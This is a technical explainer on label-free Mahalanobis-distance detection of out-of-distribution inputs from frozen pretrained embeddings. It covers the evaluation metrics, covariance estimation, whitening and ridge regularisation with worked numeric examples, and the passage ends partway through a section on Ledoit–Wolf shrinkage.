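# Label-free Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection on frozen pretrained embeddings

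## The detection task, frozen encoders and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning system was not built for. For example, a bank's chat assistant might rely on an intent classifier, a model that sorts each message into one of a fixed list of requests, such as transferring money, reporting fraud or changing a PIN. If a customer types "is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator", the classifier has no category for food, so it picks the highest-scoring banking request and the customer gets an irrelevant answer. A detector in front of the classifier decides whether a message is the kind the assistant handles. If it isn't, the assistant can say so or pass the customer to a person.

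A classifier's own confidence is an unreliable way to detect OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They also found that confidence tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ordinary ones, so it is somewhat useful for detection, but it requires a classifier, which needs labels to train.

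Label-free Mahalanobis distance detects unusual inputs without a classifier. A pretrained network with fixed weights turns each message or image into a list of numbers. One Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, describes where the lists from known-good inputs fall. The detector flags a new input when its list is too far from the Gaussian's centre. Differences count for more in directions where good inputs vary little. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this method on images and text in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*.

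### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind the system is built to handle, and the Gaussian is fitted to a sample of them. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the system. The rice question comes from CLINC150, a collection of 23,700 short requests that Larson, Mahendran and colleagues introduced in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). It is ID there because one of the collection's 150 intents is food expiration, but it would be OOD for a bank's assistant. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accordingly leaves the meaning of "distribution" to the application.

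*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used image benchmark, formally defines a distribution as OOD if some region holds nearly all of its probability and almost none of the ID distribution's. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier, and a sentence unrelated to films is OOD for a model that rates how positive a film review is.

Their definition covers inputs paired with their labels, but a label-free detector has only the inputs. This difference matters for an input such as a blurred photograph of a dog. The benchmark counts the photograph as ID because it still shows a dog. Such a change in appearance is usually called covariate shift, while semantic shift means that the input belongs to a new category. Most research on OOD detection targets only semantic shift. A Gaussian fitted to sharp photographs without labels may well place the blurred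 photograph far from the centre. Whether that is a false alarm or a useful warning depends on what the system does next.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. Suppose the ID data are CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds. CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs from other classes, is near-OOD. Handwritten digits, house numbers and close-ups of textures are far-OOD. For text, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, use the example of a banking system, where a request for an unsupported banking service is near-OOD and a request for an online TV show is far-OOD. They trained the language model RoBERTa on five examples per banking intent and rejected requests on which its confidence was low. This method caught 97.0% of the far-OOD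 requests and 78.4% of the near-OOD ones.

Papers separate near-OOD from far-OOD data in different ways, so a near-OOD result means little unless one knows which two datasets it compares. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes them by the type of shift: near-OOD data differ from the ID data only in meaning, while far-OOD data also differ in appearance. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied categories, OpenOOD abandoned sorting by meaning and grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly by construction. Under that grouping the nature photographs of iNaturalist are far-OOD, but the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists them as near. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier,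 2025) instead measured the distances between datasets, and found the same house-number images to be at middle distance from CIFAR but far from TinyImageNet, another ID set.

### From an input to a vector

An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = \phi(x)$ of $d$ numbers, called the input's embedding, where $d$ is the same for every input. The base-size image encoders below and BERT have $d = 768$, and the largest language model that Barkley and colleagues used has $d = 2{,}560$. A frozen encoder is one whose weights are not adjusted for the task. The detector uses only the embeddings, so it depends on pretraining having already put inputs with similar content near each other.

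The usual encoder for images is the Vision Transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 and maps each square to a vector, called a token. It then adds a class (CLS) token, which corresponds to no part of the image. In every layer, each token takes in information from all the others. After the last layer, the state of the CLS token serves as the embedding of the whole image, and the detector ignores the other 196 tokens. Despite its name, the CLS token doesn't require class labels, and some of the encoders below were trained without them.

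A language model splits a sentence into tokens too (words or pieces of words) and produces one state $h_i$ for each. A long sentence therefore yields more vectors than a short one, and something has to reduce them to one. Barkley and colleagues take the mean:

$$z = \frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding, the filler that brings sentences in a batch to equal length. If a sentence had three tokens with states (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2), its embedding would be (2, 2). An average over very few tokens can change sharply when another token is added. When Barkley and colleagues scored unfinished queries word by word with a different detector, the early scores were unstable and became more reliable as more words arrived.

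The encoders in the later comparisons differ mainly in what they learned from:

- The supervised ViT learned to predict the class labels of images, in collections of between 1.3 million and 303 million pictures.
- DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, learned from ImageNet pictures without labels: a "student" network learns to match the output of a slowly changing "teacher" copy of itself when the two receive different crops of the same picture.
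- DINOv2, from Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, extended that approach to 142 million curated images.
- DINOv3, from Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, used 1,689 million curated web images plus public datasets to train a model of almost seven billion parameters, from which the team distilled the small, base and large versions (S, B and L).
- CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million images paired with text found on the internet.
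- BERT is an older language model that learned by filling in words removed from text.
- Qwen3 is a family of modern generative language models, here in sizes of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

### Three meanings of "without labels"

"Label-free" means only that the Gaussian is fitted to ID inputs without their class labels. For the bank, these inputs are genuine banking messages with no intents attached. Readers can easily mistake the name for two further claims.

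The DINO models' training objective uses no labels, while the supervised ViT was trained entirely to predict them. CLIP falls in between, since a caption often names what is in the picture. Even an encoder trained without labels may have been trained on the "unknown" images. SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for ImageNet, draws its 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Siméoni and colleagues included that collection, under the name ImageNet-22k, in DINOv3's training data, so DINOv3 has probably processed many of the pictures that the benchmark presents as OOD. This overlap doesn't invalidate the test, because OOD is defined relative to the data used to fit the Gaussian, but it makes a good score weaker evidence about pictures that are also new to the encoder.

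The fitting data still have to be ID, and checking that they are takes more work than it might seem. Larson and colleagues collected some of their out-of-scope queries from the mistakes of crowd workers who had been asked to write in-scope ones. When they asked for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the responses qualified, and identifying the rest required people who knew all 150 intents well. A raw log of messages to a bank would also contain out-of-scope queries. In effect, the method uses one label per input, marking it as ID, and most papers take that label from the benchmark.

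### AUROC and FPR95

The detector gives every input a score, higher meaning more suspect, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose there are 20 ID queries, of which 19 score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19, and the other scores 30. Four OOD queries score 12.5, 22, 25 and 40.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The 4 OOD queries and 20 ID queries form 80 pairs. The OOD query at 12.5 scores higher than 12 of the ID queries, those at 22 and 25 score higher than 19 each, and the one at 40 scores higher than all 20. The OOD query therefore scores higher in 70 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

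FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the toy case, a threshold of 20 accepts 19 of the 20 ID queries. It also accepts one of the four OOD queries, the one at 12.5, so FPR95 is 25%.

Papers define the false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate differently. The definition above matches *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which treats ID as the "positive" class. OpenOOD treats OOD as positive. Read literally, its FPR is then the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. With only four OOD queries, the detector must catch all of them, which lowers the threshold to 12.5 and flags eight of the 20 ID queries, or 40%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, also treats OOD as positive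 but sets the threshold using the ID data. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, which is one reason to prefer it when comparing across papers.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, so a high AUROC can mislead when they are rare. Suppose the bank gets 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 20%. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is about 0.96. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID messages, the detector catches 80 of the 100 OOD messages but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID messages. Only about one in seven flagged messages is OOD. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD messages, about five in six flagged messages would be ID, because this threshold would still flag the same 495 ID messages.

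This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain many OOD inputs. CLINC150's test set has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope queries. On it, the same detector would raise 225 false alarms and 800 real ones, so 78% of its alarms would be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real and recall is the share of OOD inputs caught. This area depends on the share of OOD inputs, which is also its chance level (0.18 on CLINC150). It can be much lower than AUROC. For the label-free Mahalanobis score on the largest Qwen3 model, Barkley and colleagues report an area of 0.683 and an AUROC of 0.903.

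The harm from false alarms depends on the application. Larson and colleagues argue that they are acceptable in a chat assistant, since a false alarm only prompts the user to try again, while a missed query gets a completely wrong answer. Fewer false alarms are acceptable in a system that calls in a human expert at every alarm.

### Mean, covariance and eigenvectors

A Gaussian is defined by a mean and a covariance matrix. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, and the ID data were the four points (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6). The mean is the average of each coordinate, here (5, 5), and marks the centre of the points.

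The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, which is its average squared deviation from its mean. The first coordinate deviates by 3, −3, 1 and −1, so its variance is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. The second coordinate's variance is also 5. Both off-diagonal entries are the average product of the two coordinates' deviations, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. This is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

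$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cloud is long along one diagonal and thin along the other, which we can't see by looking at one coordinate at a time. These two directions are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so this direction has eigenvalue 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so that direction has eigenvalue 1. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The cloud therefore has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one.

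With 768 coordinates, there are 768 such directions, all at right angles to each other, and the covariance matrix has 295,296 separate numbers to estimate. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is called the eigenvalue spectrum. A direction whose eigenvalue is near the bottom of this list is called a low-variance direction, because ID embeddings hardly vary along it.

Two new inputs, at (7, 7) and (7, 3), are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean. The point (7, 7) lies along the rising diagonal, less than one standard deviation from the mean, where ID data are common. The point (7, 3) lies in the perpendicular direction, 2.83 standard deviations from the mean, which is farther than any of the four ID points in that direction. Neither of its coordinates is unusual alone. The Mahalanobis distance distinguishes the two inputs because it measures distance in standard deviations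 along each eigenvector.

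## How the distance score is computed

Fitting the detector happens once, on $N$ unlabelled ID inputs, and takes four steps:

1. The frozen encoder turns the inputs into embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_N$ of length $d$.
2. Averaging the embeddings gives the mean, $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i$.
3. Averaging the products of their deviations gives the covariance, $\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$.
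4. A Cholesky factorisation splits $\Sigma$ into $LL^\top$, where $L$ is a matrix with only zeros above its diagonal.

The score of a new embedding $z$ is then

$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Squaring doesn't change which inputs rank highest, so detectors usually skip the square root. Barkley and colleagues add a small constant, the ridge, to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ before factoring it. The formulas here omit the ridge. Mahalanobis (1936), in *On the generalized distance in Statistics*, defined the distance between two populations that share a covariance. The idea grew out of body measurements of Anglo-Indians in Calcutta, according to Chaudhuri (2020), in *C R Rao and Mahalanobis’ distance*.

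The factor $L$ makes it unnecessary to compute $\Sigma^{-1}$. The score equals the squared length of the vector $w$ that solves $Lw = z - \mu$. The first row of this system involves only $w_1$, the second only $w_1$ and $w_2$, and so on, so a computer can solve it from top to bottom. Take the four-point cloud with mean (5, 5), variances of 5 and a covariance of 4. Its factor is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2.24 & 0 \\ 1.79 & 1.34 \end{pmatrix}$$

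The point (7, 3) deviates from the mean by (2, −2). The first row gives $w_1 = 2/2.24 = 0.89$, and the second then gives $w_2 = -2.68$. The score is the sum of their squares, 0.8 + 7.2 = 8. The point (7, 7), at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, scores only 0.89.

### Time and memory

Suppose the ID data are 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and $d = 768$. The arithmetic after the encoder is small:

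| Step | Approximate operations | For this example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and covariance | $Nd^2$ | 29 billion |
| Factorisation | $d^3/3$ | 150 million |
| Scoring one embedding | $d^2/2$ | 295,000 |

A base-size Vision Transformer applies about 86 million weights to each of 197 tokens, which takes about 17 billion multiplications per image. Embedding the 50,000 images therefore takes far more computation than the rest of the fit. Scoring a new image adds less than one fifty-thousandth to the computation in the encoder pass.

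A program can compute the covariance without memory growing with $N$ by processing the images in batches and keeping only a running sum of the embeddings and a running sum of the products $zz^\top$. The covariance is the average product minus $\mu\mu^\top$. The running sums take about $d^2$ numbers, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each for $d = 768$ and 26 megabytes for the largest Qwen3 embeddings. Storing all 50,000 image embeddings would take 154 megabytes. The subtraction can lose precision when the two quantities are large and nearly equal. Using eight-byte numbers, or computing the mean first and the deviations in a second pass over the embeddings, reduces this loss.

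One encoder pass per input is enough because the score depends on the input only through $z$. If the system already runs the encoder for its main task, the detector can reuse that embedding and needs no extra pass. Many other detectors need more than one pass. In the comparison by Barkley and colleagues, four detectors based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, need between 10 and 10,000 network passes per image.

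### The score along each eigenvector

The formula for $S$ combines all the coordinates, so it is hard to see which differences raise the score. Eigenvectors separate them. Let $u_1, \dots, u_d$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, each of length 1, and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ their eigenvalues. Putting the eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, gives $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$. Because the eigenvectors are at right angles, $U^\top$ undoes $U$, and so $\Sigma^{-1} = U\Lambda^{-1}U^\top$. Now let $y = U^\top(z-\mu)$, so that $y_i = u_i^\top(z-\mu)$ is how far the embedding lies from the mean in direction $i$. Substituting gives

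$$S(z) = y^\top \Lambda^{-1} y = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Since $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, each term is the square of how many standard deviations the embedding lies from the mean in that direction. No term is negative, so ordinary values in the other directions can't cancel a very unusual value in one. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use this form to study which directions matter. They call the label-free score the marginal Mahalanobis distance and negate it so that a high value means a normal input.

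Suppose the mean is (0, 0), the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 0.04, and the two are uncorrelated. The eigenvectors are then just the coordinate axes. Compare two new points:

- The point (4, 0) scores $4^2/4 = 4$.
- The point (0, 1) scores $1^2/0.04 = 25$.

The point (4, 0) is four times as far from the mean as (0, 1) in Euclidean distance, but it is only two standard deviations away, while (0, 1) is five. The point (4, 1) has both deviations and scores 29. The points that score 4 form a long, thin ellipse that extends 4 units from the mean along the first axis and 0.4 along the second.

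Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, measured how much this weighting helps on real embeddings. They tried to detect defects in photographs from 15 categories of objects and textures, including pills and screws. They fitted each detector to defect-free photographs only, using a frozen image classifier as the encoder. At the encoder stage where the Mahalanobis distance did best, Euclidean distance from the mean reached an average AUROC of 0.829. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation raised this to 0.851, and the full Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between coordinates, reached 0.967, so most of the gain came from the correlations. They used a more stable estimate of the covariance than the plain average in step 3, which might not have done as well.

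### Euclidean distance after whitening

Whitening is a linear map that removes correlations between coordinates and gives each coordinate a variance of 1. In the last example, it divides the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.2. The point (4, 0) moves to (2, 0) and the point (0, 1) moves to (0, 5). Their squared Euclidean distances from the mean are then 4 and 25, the same as their scores.

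This works for any covariance that has an inverse. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that a matrix $W$ whitens the data if $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$. The squared length of a whitened deviation is then

$$\|W(z-\mu)\|^2 = (z-\mu)^\top W^\top W (z-\mu) = S(z)$$

Infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition. One is $L^{-1}$ from the Cholesky factorisation. Another is $\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$, which rotates the data onto the eigenvectors and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. Kessy and colleagues show that all whitening matrices differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Rotations and reflections don't change lengths, so the choice of matrix doesn't affect the score.

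### The link to Gaussian density

A Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ has the density

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d \det\Sigma}}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

The exponent is $-\frac{1}{2}S(z)$. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2 gives

$$-2\log p(z) = S(z) + d\log 2\pi + \log\det\Sigma$$

The last two terms are the same for every input, so $S$ is minus twice the log-density plus a constant. Flagging the inputs with the highest scores therefore flags those with the lowest densities. In the two-dimensional example, the density at (4, 0) is 14% of its value at the mean, and the density at (0, 1) is about 0.0004% of that value.

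This interpretation of the score comes from the fitted Gaussian, but $S$ can be computed even if the embeddings aren't Gaussian, because it requires only a mean and an invertible covariance.

### Why ID embeddings lie in a shell

If the embeddings follow a Gaussian, whitening turns them into $d$ independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. $S$ is the sum of their squares, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so $S$ has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$.

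For $d = 768$, the score has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39, so about 95% of ID inputs score between 691 and 845. In the whitened space, ID inputs lie roughly 27.7 units from the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so they form a thin shell with almost nothing inside it. The chance that an ID input scores below 384, half the mean score, is less than one in $10^{32}$.

Embeddings rarely land near the mean, even though the density is highest there, because there is very little space near the mean compared with farther out. An embedding lands there only if its deviations are unusually small across most of the 768 directions. With two directions this happens often, and 39% of points score below 1. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the high-dimensional case with a Gaussian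 over images, centred on a plain grey one. The grey image has the highest density, yet random draws never resemble it.

The average of $S$ over the embeddings used for fitting is $d$ whether or not the data are Gaussian, because it equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$, which is the $d \times d$ identity matrix. An average score close to 768 is therefore no evidence that the Gaussian fits. The narrow spread of scores does depend on the Gaussian assumption, and real embeddings can have a much wider spread. Even for Gaussian data, the chi-squared law is only approximate when $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are estimates. *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index* gives an F distribution as the exact law.

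### What a very low score means

For Gaussian data with $d = 768$, a score of 500 would be almost seven standard deviations below the average score, which means the embedding is unusually close to the mean. The usual one-sided test flags only high scores, so it accepts this input. It would even accept an embedding exactly at the mean, which scores 0, the lowest possible value, although *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that such an input could reasonably count as an outlier.

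Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is either unusually low or unusually high. For a Gaussian with a general covariance, their test amounts to flagging an input when $|S(z) - d|$ is large. They proposed it because an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, so a test that flagged only low likelihood would miss them. Barkley and colleagues list a similar failure for the likelihood from a diffusion model, which has an AUROC of 0.091 on these two datasets. That is far below chance because the house numbers nearly always had higher likelihood than the ID images.

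Embeddings from a good encoder seem to behave differently. On the same pair of datasets, the one-sided Mahalanobis score on the base-size DINOv3 model has an AUROC of 0.990, so almost all the house-number images lie farther out than the ID images. Barkley and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with the more similar CIFAR-100 and found that the OOD embeddings moved outward as the DINOv3 model got larger. In cases like these, checking for low scores adds little.

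A two-sided test based on the chi-squared law would flag many ordinary inputs as too close to the mean if real ID scores spread much more widely than the law predicts. The one-sided test avoids these false alarms, but it would miss unfamiliar inputs that an encoder places near the mean. An AUROC well below 0.5 on known OOD data would be a sign of this.

### Linear maps leave the score unchanged

Suppose someone replaces every embedding $z$ with $Az + b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ a fixed vector, and then refits the Gaussian. The new mean is $A\mu + b$, the new covariance is $A\Sigma A^\top$, and each deviation from the mean becomes $A(z-\mu)$. The new score is

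$$(z-\mu)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A (z-\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu) = S(z)$$

because $(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} = (A^\top)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}$, and the factors of $A$ cancel. For example, multiplying the second coordinate by 10 in the two-dimensional example raises its variance from 0.04 to 4 and moves the point (0, 1) to (0, 10). Its score is $10^2/4$, which is still 25. Its Euclidean distance from the mean rises from 1 to 10, so by that measure it is now farther out than (4, 0).

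Rescaling, rotating or whitening the embeddings before computing this score therefore has no benefit apart from any gain in numerical accuracy. This invariance also limits what the eigenvalues can explain on their own, because a linear map can make them all equal to 1 without changing any score. Detection depends on how far OOD inputs deviate in each direction relative to the ID variance in that direction.

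Other changes do affect the score, such as dropping coordinates, which is linear but not invertible, or scaling every embedding to length 1, which isn't linear. Adding a fixed ridge to the covariance also breaks the invariance. Multiplying every embedding by 10 multiplies the variances by 100, so the same ridge is 100 times smaller relative to them.

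## Estimating the covariance and adding a ridge

The detector estimates the variance in each direction from the $N$ ID embeddings. Errors do the most harm where the variance is small. If the true variance is 0.04 and the estimate is 0.01, a deviation in that direction counts four times as much as it should. If the estimate is 0, the formula divides by zero.

### Why the covariance may have no inverse

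Any three points lie on a plane, so three embeddings in three dimensions have zero variance perpendicular to that plane. In general, the deviations of $N$ embeddings from their mean sum to zero, so the last deviation follows from the others. The deviations therefore span at most $N-1$ dimensions, and the covariance has at most $N-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. If $N$ is no larger than the embedding dimension $d$, at least one eigenvalue is zero and the matrix is singular, so it has no inverse. With $d = 768$, the detector needs at least 769 embeddings to invert the covariance.

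More data doesn't always make the covariance invertible. Many Vision Transformers end with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of each embedding's coordinates from that embedding, rescales the result, and then multiplies and shifts each coordinate by learned constants. One weighted sum of the coordinates therefore has the same value for every image, so the variance in that direction is zero however large $N$ is. Barkley and colleagues take their DINOv3 and supervised ViT embeddings after this step. The weighted sum has the same value for OOD images too, so this direction doesn't help detect them, but it still prevents inversion. Rounding can also cause the problem. The developers of Fortuna, an Amazon Web Services library, note in a code comment that a covariance may be invertible at eight bytes per number but singular at four.

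### Variances that come out too small

Suppose $N$ is larger than $d$ and the true variance is 1 in every direction. The eigenvectors of the estimated covariance are the directions in which the sample happens to vary most and least, so chance makes the largest eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small. For large $d$ and $N$, the eigenvalues range from about $(1-\sqrt{d/N})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/N})^2$, which is 0.14 to 2.62 when $d = 768$ and $N = 2{,}000$. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) points out that neither the eigenvalues nor the eigenvectors converge to the true ones in high dimensions.

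The embeddings used for fitting hide the problem, because their average score is $d$ by construction. New ID embeddings don't share the accidents of the sample and deviate more in the directions whose variance is too low. If the data are Gaussian, their average score is about

$$\frac{d\,N}{N-d-2}$$

For $d = 768$ this gives:

| $N$ | Smallest eigenvalue (true value 1) | Average score of new ID inputs | Ratio to fitting inputs |
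|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 3,339 | 4.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 1,249 | 1.63 |
| 5,000 | 0.37 | 908 | 1.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 832 | 1.08 |
| 50,000 | 0.77 | 780 | 1.02 |

With 2,000 embeddings, a threshold based on the fitting scores would flag almost every new ID input. Rippel and colleagues had this problem when they fitted to photographs of defect-free products, with at most a few hundred per category. Their threshold should have flagged 0.3% of good products but flagged 99.8%, until they enlarged the fitting set with altered copies of the photographs.

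*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) simulated the effect with Gaussian data in 2,000 dimensions. To stand out from new ID points, an OOD point needed an unsquared Mahalanobis distance above 62 when $N$ was 5,000 and above 50 when $N$ was 20,000. These figures agree with the formula, which puts the average new ID point at about 58 and 47, respectively.

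Raising every new input's score by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking or AUROC, but the errors in the weights also make ID scores more spread out. For Gaussian data with large $d$ and $N$, a shift of the OOD inputs raises their scores by only $\sqrt{1-d/N}$ times as many standard deviations as it would with the true covariance. For $d = 768$, that factor is 0.99 with 50,000 embeddings, 0.78 with 2,000 and 0.48 with 1,000. It reaches zero at $N = d$. In another simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues, with 2,000 dimensions and two ID classes of 1,000 points each, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 0.5, while a detector based on local density stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 points per class, the gap narrowed.

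Real embeddings show a similar loss. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) trained RoBERTa on five examples per intent and scored requests by their distance to the nearest intent's mean. With the same encoder, AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance from those 60 examples and 0.99 when they estimated it from 30,000. Most of the gain came within the first 400.

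### What the ridge does

Adding a ridge $\lambda > 0$ to the diagonal of the covariance gives $\Sigma + \lambda I$. (With a subscript, $\lambda_i$ is still an eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.) Since $(\Sigma + \lambda I)u_i = (\lambda_i + \lambda)u_i$, the eigenvectors stay the same and every eigenvalue rises by $\lambda$. The score becomes

$$S_\lambda(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i + \lambda}$$

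With the ridge added, every eigenvalue is at least $\lambda$, so the inverse exists and no direction has a weight above $1/\lambda$. Directions with variance much larger than $\lambda$ keep nearly all of their weight, and a direction with variance equal to $\lambda$ loses half of it. Directions with variance much smaller than $\lambda$ all get a weight of about $1/\lambda$, so random differences between their estimated variances hardly matter.

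*Efficient Anomaly Detection via Matrix Sketching* (2018) calls a sum of this form the ridge leverage score and connects it with the assumption that the data contain some Gaussian noise. Adding independent noise of variance $\lambda$ to every coordinate would turn the covariance $\Sigma$ into $\Sigma + \lambda I$.

As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the score returns to the ordinary Mahalanobis score if $\Sigma$ is invertible. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, all the weights approach $1/\lambda$, and the ranking approaches the one by Euclidean distance from the mean. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.04, the points (4, 0) and (0, 1) score 4 and 25 without a ridge. At $\lambda = 1$ the scores are

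$$\frac{16}{4+1} = 3.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{0.04+1} \approx 0.96$$

so their order reverses. The two points tie at $\lambda = 0.224$. At $\lambda = 100$, the first scores about 15 times as high as the second, close to the ratio of their squared Euclidean distances, which is 16.

The ridge also lowers the average score of the fitting data from $d$ to $\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda)$. In the example, it falls from 2 to 0.84 at $\lambda = 1$. The chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom then no longer describes ID scores, even for Gaussian data.

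### The same ridge is strong for one encoder and weak for another

The ridge has the units of a variance, so whether it is large or small depends on the variances it is added to. Barkley and colleagues use $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ for every encoder, from the smallest DINOv3 to the largest Qwen3, and report no sweep over other values.

Some detectors scale every embedding to length 1, as *Mahalanobis++* (2025) proposes. The coordinate variances then sum to at most 1, so with $d = 1{,}024$ their average is below 0.001, and a ridge of $10^{-4}$ is more than a tenth of that average. If a few directions hold most of the variance, many of the others may have variances below $10^{-4}$, and their weights then depend mainly on the ridge. If the coordinate variances are instead near 1, the same ridge is about one ten-thousandth of the average and matters only in directions with almost no variance.

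It matters a great deal in those directions. If ID embeddings don't vary at all in a direction, a deviation of 0.1 along it adds $0.1^2/10^{-4} = 100$ to the score, more than twice the standard deviation of the scores of Gaussian ID embeddings with $d = 768$. That deviation is a tenth of the length of a unit vector but less than 1% of the length of an embedding whose 768 coordinates are each around 1.

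Other papers add even smaller constants. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) adds $10^{-5}$ for numerical stability, and *SABRE* (2026) adds $10^{-6}$ on unit-length embeddings, in addition to another correction to the covariance. We can't tell which of these ridges is the strongest without knowing the variances of the embeddings. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed fraction of the average variance, $m = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$, avoids this problem, because multiplying all the embeddings by 10 then doesn't change the ranking.

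### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

Shrinkage replaces the covariance with a weighted average of itself and a sphere of the same average variance:

$$\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\Sigma + \rho\, m I, \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

Taking out the factor $1-\rho$ gives

$$\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\left(\Sigma + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, m I\right)$$

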